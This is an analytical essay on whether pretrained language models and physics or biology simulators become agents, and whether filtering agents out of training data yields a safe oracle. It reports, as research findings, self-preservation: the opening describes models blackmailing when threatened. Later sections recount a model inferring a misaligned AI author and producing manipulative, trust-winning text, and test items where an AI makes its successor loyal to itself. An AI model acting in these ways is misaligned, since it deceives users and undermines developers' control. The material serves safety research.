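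These cases show agent-like behaviour that nobody asked for, but they don't show that pretraining caused it. The systems had been trained further after pretraining and were running inside scaffolds that let them act. LawZero acknowledges that such studies tend to reveal signs of implicit agency without necessarily identifying its source, and that some of the set-ups were contrived. When the experimenters told Claude, Anthropic's model, to put ethical principles first, it stopped blackmailing.

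A supporter of the simulator view could read the blackmail as the continuation of a familiar kind of story, in which a threatened machine fights back. The victim is harmed either way, but the remedy depends on whether the drive belongs to a character or to the model. If it belongs to a character, a different prompt can bring up another character without it. If training has built it into the model, it should influence every character the model plays, whether villain, detective or helpful assistant. The ease with which Claude stopped fits the character reading a little better, although an instruction can also suppress a drive that is still there.

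### Chess models and the skill of the player

Chess allows a cleaner test of part of this, because ratings measure how good a player is. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human games from a public website. The models learned to predict the next character from text that contained only the written moves, without the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million adjustable numbers, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just repeating old games.

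Karvonen then used a linear probe to test whether the network represented the players' skill. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input and can do little computing of its own. In distinguishing players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, the probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of the same size. The trained model had apparently learned to estimate how strong the players were, which helps it predict their moves because strong and weak players choose different ones.

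To check that the model uses this estimate, Karvonen changed it. One method averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 high-skill games, did the same for 2,000 low-skill games, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting "skill vector" while the model plays should make it predict a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The larger model played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish:

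| Starting position | Wins, unchanged | Wins, skill added | Wins, skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the games that opened with random moves, the unchanged model played far below its ability. Karvonen suggests that the random opening looked like weak play, so the model predicted more weak moves. A predictor should behave this way even if it loses the game as a result, whereas an agent trying to win would play as well as it could from the same position.

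Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested whether a model loses chess knowledge when it imitates a beginner. They used Maia-2, which predicts human moves and takes the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They probed the model for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen. Average probe accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by about half a percentage point across the eleven rating levels. So the model still represents the threat when it predicts that a beginner will miss it.

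Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a move. On positions held out from the retraining, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This is a favourable test, because the sample contains only positions that Maia-2 already gets right at high ratings. They caution that the result shows where in the model the better move can be recovered, which may not be where the model normally adjusts its level of play.

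Both experiments support the simulator view on skill. How well the model plays depends on the player it is imitating, so it may be capable of better play than it shows. Similarly, an oracle built from a language model could give a confused person's answer to a question phrased the way a confused person would phrase it, even if it is capable of a better answer. But chess players all want to win, so these experiments cannot show whether a model's goals change as readily as its skill when it imitates someone else.

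### Why simulated agents make poor agents

Agents simulated by a predictive model can perform poorly even if the model predicts perfectly. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes two causes that more data of the same kind can't remove.

One is the auto-suggestive delusion, which earlier researchers had identified. Suppose a model learns from the records of an expert trader who always knows whether a share is about to rise. The records contain the trades and the profits but not the expert's private information. Every recorded purchase precedes a profit, so the model correctly learns that a purchase by this trader predicts a profit. When the model generates a purchase itself, it still predicts a profit, even though it has no private information. Language models may do something similar when they guess that a paper's author is called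 Maxwell and then treat their own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it.

Douglas and colleagues add a concept of their own, predictor-policy incoherence, and illustrate it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses.

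Suppose a predictor is trained on players who choose at random, and is then asked what a winning player does first. Half the players start with a diamond, and a quarter of those play two more, so one player in eight wins that way. The other half start with a heart, and half of them win, which is one player in four. Winners are therefore twice as likely to have started with a heart as with a diamond, so the predictor gives a diamond a probability of only 1/3. This is exactly right as a prediction about the players, but it makes a bad strategy. After playing a diamond, the simulated winner would always play two more, yet the probability of the first card is based on how rarely the random players did so.

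Training the model on its own winning games fixes the problem. In the card game, the chance of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and keeps rising. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many states, actions and moves, repeating this procedure leads to an optimal strategy, as long as the starting strategy gives every action some chance.

Their experiments with small models mostly agree. In one game, a model trained on experts who knew the code had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, so the model could learn only the ten. At first it predicted success too confidently after its own guesses at the other five. Further training on its own attempts cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model opened the padlock only slightly more often (17.1% of the time, up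 from 16.3%).

In the other experiment, a random opponent played noughts and crosses against a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised the model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The proof shows only that incoherence falls in the long run.

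So a pretrained model may be a poor foundation for an effective agent, and further training on its own output improves it. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so this finding gives some theoretical support to LawZero's claim about the later stage of training. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately keep the incoherence to limit what simulated agents can do.

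### What reinforcement learning changes

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers. The base models were Llama 2 and OLMo, two openly available models that are now old. On nine collections of text, the versions with RLHF were consistently worse at predicting the next token than the versions without it, even on transcripts of chat assistants, the kind of text RLHF had trained them to produce. The gap remained after both versions received extra training on the target texts.

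After reinforcement learning, the models were much better at predicting their own writing. When continuing its own text, a model with reinforcement learning gave its top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also generated 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. After reinforcement learning, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of its answers on average. The answers tended to contain the same phrases in the same order, with more varied text in between. A linear probe could also predict upcoming words from the model's internal state more accurately than it could from the base model's.

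Li and colleagues interpret the repeated phrases as a kind of outline. An agent carrying out a long plan benefits if its own later steps are predictable, while a predictor of other people's text must stay as uncertain as the text is unpredictable. They therefore suspect that a model of fixed size can't avoid a trade-off between predicting and acting.

LawZero cites this work as showing that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards strategising to achieve its goals, but the measurements don't establish that. Prediction error, repetition and looking ahead by a few words would all fit a model that pursues goals, but they would equally fit one that has learned a small stock of well-rewarded templates. The loss of predictive accuracy still matters directly for an oracle, because an oracle's purpose is to predict accurately.

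Measuring goals themselves is harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that somebody gives it. Their formula is

(actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, and a model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm but only reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random stacking. The formula separates effort from ability, so a model that measures badly still scores 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring ability allows.

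Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 on simulated block-building tasks. They measured each model's skills separately, then estimated how well it could do if it used all of them. Most models did worse than that. Models often took too few measurements of the blocks when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, although they measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

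These results don't settle the dispute over implicit agency. All eight models tested were chat models, so Everitt and colleagues couldn't compare them with versions that had only been pretrained. They also measured a model's effort towards the user's goal, whereas LawZero is worried about goals the user didn't give it. A perfectly obedient model with no preferences of its own could score 1.

A better test would look for the same bias across many simulated characters, before and after reinforcement learning. According to *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), studies of reinforcement learning's contribution have mainly concerned mathematics and coding. One study it cites, by Gandhi and colleagues, found that different base models showed different amounts of checking and backtracking after the same kind of training. This suggests that the effects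 of reinforcement learning depend partly on what a model learned in pretraining, at least for habits of reasoning.

### When the likeliest author is a misaligned AI

Hubinger and colleagues argue that even if the simulator view is entirely right and a pretrained model has no goals, the model could still be dangerous, because it may infer that a misaligned AI wrote its prompt and continue the text as that AI would.

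They illustrate the inference with chess. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, it was almost certainly a computer. Similarly, as AI systems improve, a prompt that calls for outstanding work becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. The growing amount of AI-written text online also makes an AI author more likely.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Say a predictor puts the chance that a misaligned AI wrote a given research report at one in a thousand. A human report contains a complete solution to a certain famous problem one time in a million, and a report by such an AI contains an apparent solution one time in a hundred. Now a user writes a prompt in which the report announces a complete solution. The odds of an AI author to a human one become

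(0.001 × 0.01) : (0.999 × 0.000001),

or about ten to one. The user hoped for a brilliant human's work and gets the model's best guess at what a misaligned AI would publish, which might be a flawed solution designed to win the reader's trust.

A model that predicts what a manipulator would write still counts as non-agentic, because it isn't pursuing an outcome and its answer doesn't depend on what the answer will cause. But its output is text that a manipulator would have chosen for its effect. That text can be untrustworthy even if the model isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

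Hubinger and colleagues offer only thin evidence that models already make this kind of inference. They gave an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series the title "The future of AI", had it write a short article, and asked who the author was. It answered "an AI writer". When they asked before it had written the article, it gave a human-sounding name, Sophia. This is consistent with the model inferring the author from the text it had just written. But developers had already tuned the model to follow instructions, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this might have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

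They propose asking only for things that humans could plausibly have written, and wording the prompt so that a human remains the most likely author. This limits how far the oracle can go beyond human work. Asking what researchers will publish decades from now removes that limit, but the answer then depends on whatever AI systems the model predicts will exist by then. The prediction is probably safe to read if those systems are likely to be safe, but the method fails if they aren't, which is when people need it.

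The danger exists even if no misaligned AI wrote any of the training data. A capable predictor only has to represent the possibility that such systems exist, and ordinary human writing about AI would be enough for that. Deleting every AI-written page would lower the starting odds in the example above, but not to zero.

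## Would agents appear in a model of pure physics or biology?

A more drastic remedy than deleting AI-written pages would be to delete human writing too and train an oracle only on physics or biology. One objection is that agents are physical, so a good enough model of physics would generate them anyway.

The objection has three premises:

1. Agents consist of matter, and everything they do follows from the laws of physics.
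2. An accurate enough model of physics, run forward for long enough from a suitable starting state, generates whatever physics would generate from that state.
3. Physics has generated agents from a starting state that contained none.

If all three hold, a model that contains no concept of an agent could still generate agents. Whether a particular model would do so depends on how accurate it is, how long it runs and what it starts from.

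### How far the premises hold

Few scientists would dispute that agents consist of matter. The equations of physics have no term for hunger, but no experiment has found that the atoms in a hungry animal violate them.

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) accepts that living agents are physical but denies that a digital simulation of one has any motivation. Kiefer argues that random fluctuations in a living thing's physical parts help to drive its behaviour, whereas a digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations for its code to run correctly. On this view, a simulated animal might search for food without wanting any. This would change the wording of the conclusion, but it matters less for safety, because a simulated swindler's letter would be just as misleading if the simulation had no motivation.

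The premise about accuracy doesn't require the model to get every detail right. Small errors in a model of the weather grow quickly. If they double every day, then after 20 days an error of one part in a million is as large as the quantity being predicted, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The model then puts storms on the wrong dates, though it may still produce the right kinds of storm. Similarly, a model of physics could generate living things without reproducing the actual history of life.

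But a learned model is reliably accurate only in conditions like those in its training data. A model trained on simple gases could match every gas measurement and still be badly wrong about the long carbon molecules that life depends on, no matter how long it ran.

Earth shows that physics can produce agents, but it provides very little evidence about how often this happens, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where agents arose, whether such planets are common or extremely rare.

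### Fluids, crystals and the cost of evolution

Many physical models will never contain an agent. A model of water in a pipe usually stores one pressure and one velocity for each small block of space, so it cannot represent a cell membrane or a gene, however long it runs.

A model of a crystal may track every atom, so it could represent more, but it starts from a plain crystal and covers very little time. Such simulations typically advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so a billion steps cover one microsecond. In that time, a swimming bacterium would move about a hundred-thousandth of its length.

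Suppose instead that somebody simulated the early oceans atom by atom until life evolved. The oceans contain roughly 10⁴⁷ atoms. If life took 300 million years to appear (about 10¹⁶ seconds) and each step covered 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the simulation would need 10³¹ steps and 10⁷⁸ updates of single atoms. A computer that made 10¹⁸ updates per second would need 10⁶⁰ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

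Nobody knows how much water or time life needed, but simulating even a tonne of water for a thousand years would take the same computer about 10¹⁹ times the age of the universe. A coarser model could take far less computing time, but it would have to include whatever made life possible. So agents could appear in such a simulation in principle, but nobody is going to produce them this way by accident.

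### Self-replicating programs from random code

Researchers have looked for something like the origin of life in artificial worlds that take far less computation to run. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. A byte can take 256 values, and only ten of them were instructions, such as "move this pointer" or "copy this byte".

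In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into a single 128-byte program, ran it, then cut it in half and returned both halves to the soup. The instructions acted on the same string that contained them, so programs could rewrite themselves and their partners. Nobody scored or selected the programs.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since thousands of copies compress far better than random bytes. A typical replicator was a short loop that copied itself, byte by byte, over whatever program it was paired with.

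The replicators usually arose after the runs began. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped the runs after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000. When they added one hand-written replicator to the soup, replicators took over in 22% of runs in the same time. Turning off random mutation made little difference to the longer runs. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

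Two of the same researchers later revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that could find a single replicator before it spread. The detector runs a program with random partners for five generations and counts how many of the program's 64 bytes survive. In a close variant of the original soup, they tested an average of 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared. The average was 29 million when they drew programs completely at random, and 450,000 when they drew about half of the bytes from the instructions.

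Random search with well-chosen odds therefore found replicators faster than the soup did, although the programs still had to interact for a replicator to take over. This agrees with older work by Koza, who, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

The rarity of replicators among random programs seems to matter most. One in 29 million is only slightly rarer than the odds of getting three particular bytes by chance, which are about one in 17 million (256³). If a replicator needed 20 particular bytes, only about one in 10⁴⁸ random programs would be one. This may explain why, in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise in a minimal language called SUBLEQ. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, but the shortest ones people have written by hand are much longer than in the other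 languages. Nobody knows how rare the first replicators were in Earth's chemistry.

These experiments support part of the argument, because copying appeared in a world with simple rules without anyone programming it. However, a loop that copies bytes isn't obviously an agent. Replication makes natural selection possible, but it would take a long period of selection to get from there to anything that looks for food.

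### Foraging without a reward

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have studied that later stage. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) says the work differs from ordinary machine learning because nobody defined success for the system. Creatures that gathered more resources had more offspring, and only random mutation changed their behaviour.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues ran these worlds on grids of up to 1,024 × 1,024 cells, with populations of over 60,000 (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025). Each creature had its own small neural network, with 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. To survive and reproduce, it had to collect water, energy and "biomass", the material bodies are made of. A child received a copy of its parent's network with small random changes.

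One set of worlds had a beach. In a typical run without a compass sense, creatures wandered onto the land, couldn't find their way back to the water and died there, so biomass piled up on the land until the population starved. The last creature died after about 185,000 steps. After about 150,000 steps in a typical run with a compass, some creatures began travelling inland to eat the biomass and then returning to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach of biomass, and the population lasted for the full 2 million steps. On grids of 256 × 256 cells and larger, this behaviour evolved in every run with a compass.

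In other worlds, Bejjani and colleagues compared creatures that could see with ones that couldn't. The sighted creatures moved less and ate more. They attacked each other fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks were fatal.

So removing the reward doesn't prevent goal-directed behaviour from developing. But Bejjani and colleagues started with agents. Every creature began with sensors, a neural network and a list of actions that included eating, attacking and reproducing, so evolution only had to shape when they used each action. Replicators have arisen from random code, and foraging has evolved in ready-made creatures, but neither line of research shows a soup of random code producing something that forages.

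### A bacterium swimming towards food

Goal-directed behaviour is already in the data for a model of biology, so the model doesn't have to simulate evolution to produce it. Even bacteria seem to show it. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims towards sugar and some other chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

The cell swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. As it swims, it compares the chemical's current concentration with the level a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it swims for longer when it is heading in the right direction.

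A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last an average of 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. After each tumble, both directions are equally likely. An average run towards the sugar covers 30 micrometres and an average run away covers 20, so on average the cell gets 10 micrometres closer for every 2.5 seconds of swimming, or about 1.4 centimetres per hour. It does this without choosing its direction or storing any representation of where the sugar is.

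A predictor trained only on the tracks of swimming cells would have to learn this pattern, and would produce food-seeking cells when run forward. Whether those cells would be agents depends on the definition. A cell might count as an agent because its behaviour reliably favours one outcome over others, and because it has a few actions and a very short memory. But its whole strategy is one fixed reaction to a chemical signal, and it also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food.

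*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other living organisms as agents, under a working definition it describes as very weak. LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree, and a bacterium would presumably score low, but above zero, on all three of LawZero's factors.

### Three tests for an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by asking how people explain things. As *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes, an observer can take a physical stance and predict a system from its parts and the laws of physics, or take an intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

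The physical stance is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. There is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

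Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Let G be the average probability that a set of goal-based descriptions gives to the observed behaviour, and let M be the same for a set of mechanical descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

G / (G + M).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the goal-based descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and occasionally made mistakes. In the mechanical ones, each move depended on the triangle's previous move and whatever lay directly in front of it.

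The odds favoured a mechanical description by over 100 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and favoured a goal by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36.

The answer also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In one test, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed a single goal throughout strongly favoured the mechanical description, but one who allowed for a change of goal favoured the goal-based description just as strongly.

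In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this method looks only at what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent with the goal of stopping the water. They instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects and it had the chance to learn about the change. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

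One of their examples is a mouse on an icy track. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise, and the mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. Its chance of reaching the cheese by going right is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that has learned about the new ice goes left, so it is an agent, while a clockwork mouse built to go right keeps going right.

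By this test, the thermostat with crossed wires isn't an agent, because it keeps the cooler running. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished program can't adapt, but training would have produced a different program if its actions had had different effects.

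A bacterium looks much like the thermostat on this test. If an experimenter put an antibiotic next to the sugar, the cell would keep following its rule and swim towards the sugar, even though the antibiotic would kill it. Over many generations, mutants that avoided the sugar might take over, so the evolving population would adapt. The same goes for a self-replicating program in the soup.

Comparing descriptions could give either answer for the bacterium, depending on what the observer records. If the observer records every run and tumble, the rule about tumbling would probably predict the cell better, since it sets off in the wrong direction about half the time. But "they go to the sugar" might be the better description if the observer only checks where the cells are after an hour.

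| System | Better description (Orseau and colleagues) | Would adapt by itself (Kenton and colleagues) | Would adapt together with the process that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Usually mechanical | No | No |
| Thermostat | About equal | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Depends on the detail observed | Probably not | Yes, if evolution counts |
| AlphaGo's network, frozen | Goal-based | No | Yes |

### What a ban on agents would exclude

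The tests give the most conflicting results for AlphaGo's network, which plays Go extremely well. This conflict is a problem for any rule that bans agents from an oracle's training data or simulations.

If the rule bans only systems that would adapt by themselves, it allows the game records of a frozen Go program, even though every game shows skilled pursuit of a goal. If it also bans systems that their makers or evolution would have adapted, it excludes thermostat readings and all of biology. A rule based on comparing descriptions falls somewhere in between, but two inspectors with different lists of possible goals could reach opposite conclusions about the same record.

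A regulator can't rely on an accepted definition of "agent", because there isn't one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes two computer scientists, Wooldridge and Jennings, who complained in 1995 that the word had no single accepted definition. They distinguished a weak notion, which includes autonomy and taking initiative, from a stronger one that adds beliefs and intentions. The regulator would have to specify in the rule which test to use, what threshold to apply and whether the process that made the system counts.

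The rule could be hard to apply even with a precise definition. Self-replication is a much simpler property than agency, but Knierim and colleagues found a program that scores 56 out of 64 on their detector without being a stable replicator. It shifts by two bytes each generation, but most of its bytes still match because they form a repeating pattern. Eventually, the few bytes that do the copying reach the end and break.

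None of these tests measures danger, either. A bacterium that counts as an agent cannot deceive anybody. An accurate record of human persuasion, however, might teach a model a great deal about deception. A rule that listed the abilities to keep out might therefore be more useful than a ban on agents in general.

### Why a simulated agent doesn't make the simulator an agent

Even if agents appear in a model of physics, the model itself isn't necessarily an agent. Conjecture's essay draws the same distinction between a language model and its characters.

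A program could simulate a bacterium in a stream of water. The simulated cell moves towards sugar when it can, but a strong enough current carries it away. The program calculates each new position from the previous one, without giving extra weight to outcomes in which the cell reaches the sugar.

The test of an honest historian also applies here. Suppose a laboratory will use the simulation to design an antibiotic if the simulated cell survives, and will shelve the project if it dies. The program would compute the same positions even if its output had a different effect on the laboratory. Because it wouldn't adapt, the program by itself isn't an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition either.

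Learning to simulate food-seeking cells doesn't make a model an agent. If its simulated cells reached the sugar more often than real cells do, further training on recorded tracks of real cells would correct the error. A trained model might still turn out to be an agent for another reason, such as being scored on the effects of its answers or developing a goal during training.

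## What happens when agent-containing data are left out?

Nearly all the data a developer could use to train a general oracle is text, and people wrote most of it. Leaving agents out of this data can mean four things, each stricter than the last.

A developer could drop only texts about AI systems from the training data. A stricter rule would also drop texts that depict characters with goals, human or not. An even stricter rule would drop everything an agent wrote, whatever its subject. The strictest rule would drop everything shaped by agents' choices, including instrument readings, because somebody chose what to measure.

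| | No texts about AI | No goal-seeking characters | Nothing written by agents | Nothing shaped by agents' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report about a chatbot | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Detective novel | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Mathematics textbook | In | In | Out | Out |
| Thermometer log from an airfield | In | In | In | Out |

The textbook passes the first two rules if the exercises about people sharing cakes are removed, because the rest doesn't mention AI and is about numbers, which have no goals. But a person wrote it for a purpose. If there are ten valid things to write at each line of a ten-line proof, there are ten billion valid sequences of lines, and nearly all of them don't reach the theorem. The author wrote one that does, so a model that predicts the proof well has to find steps that lead to the theorem, much as a model of the maze walker had to find steps towards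 the goal cell. The author also chose which theorems to include and set exercises that students could finish.

Even the rule against goal-seeking characters is hard to apply. The record of a chess game is a list of moves with no characters, yet it shows two people trying to win. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could help censors, points out that keyword matching removes specific facts more easily than abstract concepts, which require a trained model as the filter. Goal-seeking is a very abstract concept, so filtering it out would probably require such a model.

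Taken literally, the strictest rule excludes all data, since every data set exists because somebody decided to collect it. But the worry behind the rule is real. Suppose a drug works in half of all trials, and its maker publishes every success but only one failure in five. Out of 100 trials, the public record would contain 50 successes and 10 failures, and an accurate model of that record would give the drug an 83% chance of working. The maker's interest would bias the model even if the record contained no words, only blood measurements, just as the doubled tumour scans biased the classifier.

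### How much a filter lets through

If 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is unwanted, the filter has 100 billion tokens to remove. Catching 99% of them would leave one billion, or about 0.01% of the remaining corpus. At three-quarters of a word per token, that would fill 7,500 books of 100,000 words each. To leave only a million unwanted tokens, the filter would have to catch 99.999%.

Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. If this one removes 5% of the harmless text, the developer loses 495 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as the filter was meant to remove.

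A model can learn from the small amount of data that filtering leaves behind. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained stray French phrases. People could still get basic French out of the model.

A corpus can satisfy the mildest rule almost perfectly if it ends before computers existed. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. To keep later history out of the model, they removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from the scanned books, but they still consider it difficult to remove every modern trace. Later material has slipped into other groups' models. One, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produces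 the words "Digitized by Google". Another, whose texts were supposed to end in 1930, correctly identified the American president of 1936.

The 1913 model's later training also included text written by a modern AI. Luo and colleagues taught the model to follow instructions using replies made almost entirely of words from the old documents, but Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and human reviewers then checked them.

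The historical corpus shows how much the four rules differ. It contains very little about thinking machines, but its novels, parliamentary debates and criminal trial records are full of people pursuing their aims. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether their model is any less agentic than a modern one, but they did find that its abilities were modest. It scored 43.3% on a set of easy school science questions, while a modern model about half its size scored 77.4%. The modern model had far more text to learn from, and having less text is one drawback of any strict rule.

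A filter that misses some of the text it targets can still work well at keeping a model from learning a field of knowledge. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from a corpus of educational web pages while keeping biology, then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the result. One method dropped every document that a classifier flagged as medical. Another worked on individual tokens, and either blanked out the medical ones or left them visible without training the model to predict them.

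They then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered models did. To match the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train that model. When whole documents were dropped instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, and they did not do noticeably worse on other subjects.

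### Removing a field of knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of ignorance lasts in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. The stronger of their two filters discarded any document that contained two or more blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. The weaker filter used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents.

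When the questions didn't list answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the subject removed from their training data. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it. By contrast, attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining with a few hundred steps of training.

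The filtered models could still use facts they hadn't learned in training when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract along with the question. An oracle whose training data contained no account of manipulation might likewise make good use of one that a user pasted into the prompt.

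O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a developer could filter out agency in the same way as virology. Two earlier groups filtered toxic text from pretraining data, and their models sometimes became easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere.

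This is a conjecture that fits a handful of studies. If it is right, goal-directedness looks much more like a propensity than a set of facts. Filtering out text about people wanting things would also leave very little of the web, whereas a blocklist for biological weapons removed about 9% of the documents.

### Removing and adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered text about AI out of the training data. They wanted to find out whether a model becomes misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions, partly because it learned from people's descriptions of misaligned AI.

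The researchers trained four versions of a model, using the same model size and amount of text as O'Brien and colleagues. The first was trained on the ordinary corpus. For the second, a blocklist removed general discussion of AI and menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace the removed text. The last two versions were trained on the ordinary corpus with about 1% invented documents added, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose badly for one version and well for the other.

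The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one of them, the AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
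|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on the ordinary corpus had almost no preference on average, and the one trained with extra bad examples had even less. The filter therefore can't have removed a strong drive towards misaligned choices, and instead moved an almost neutral model towards the better option.

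Tice and colleagues describe the questions as a measure of how the model predicts an "AI assistant" character will behave. That suggests the filter changed only that character. The filtered model still generates an assistant that weighs options and picks one, and the model could have learned to do this from any story about people.

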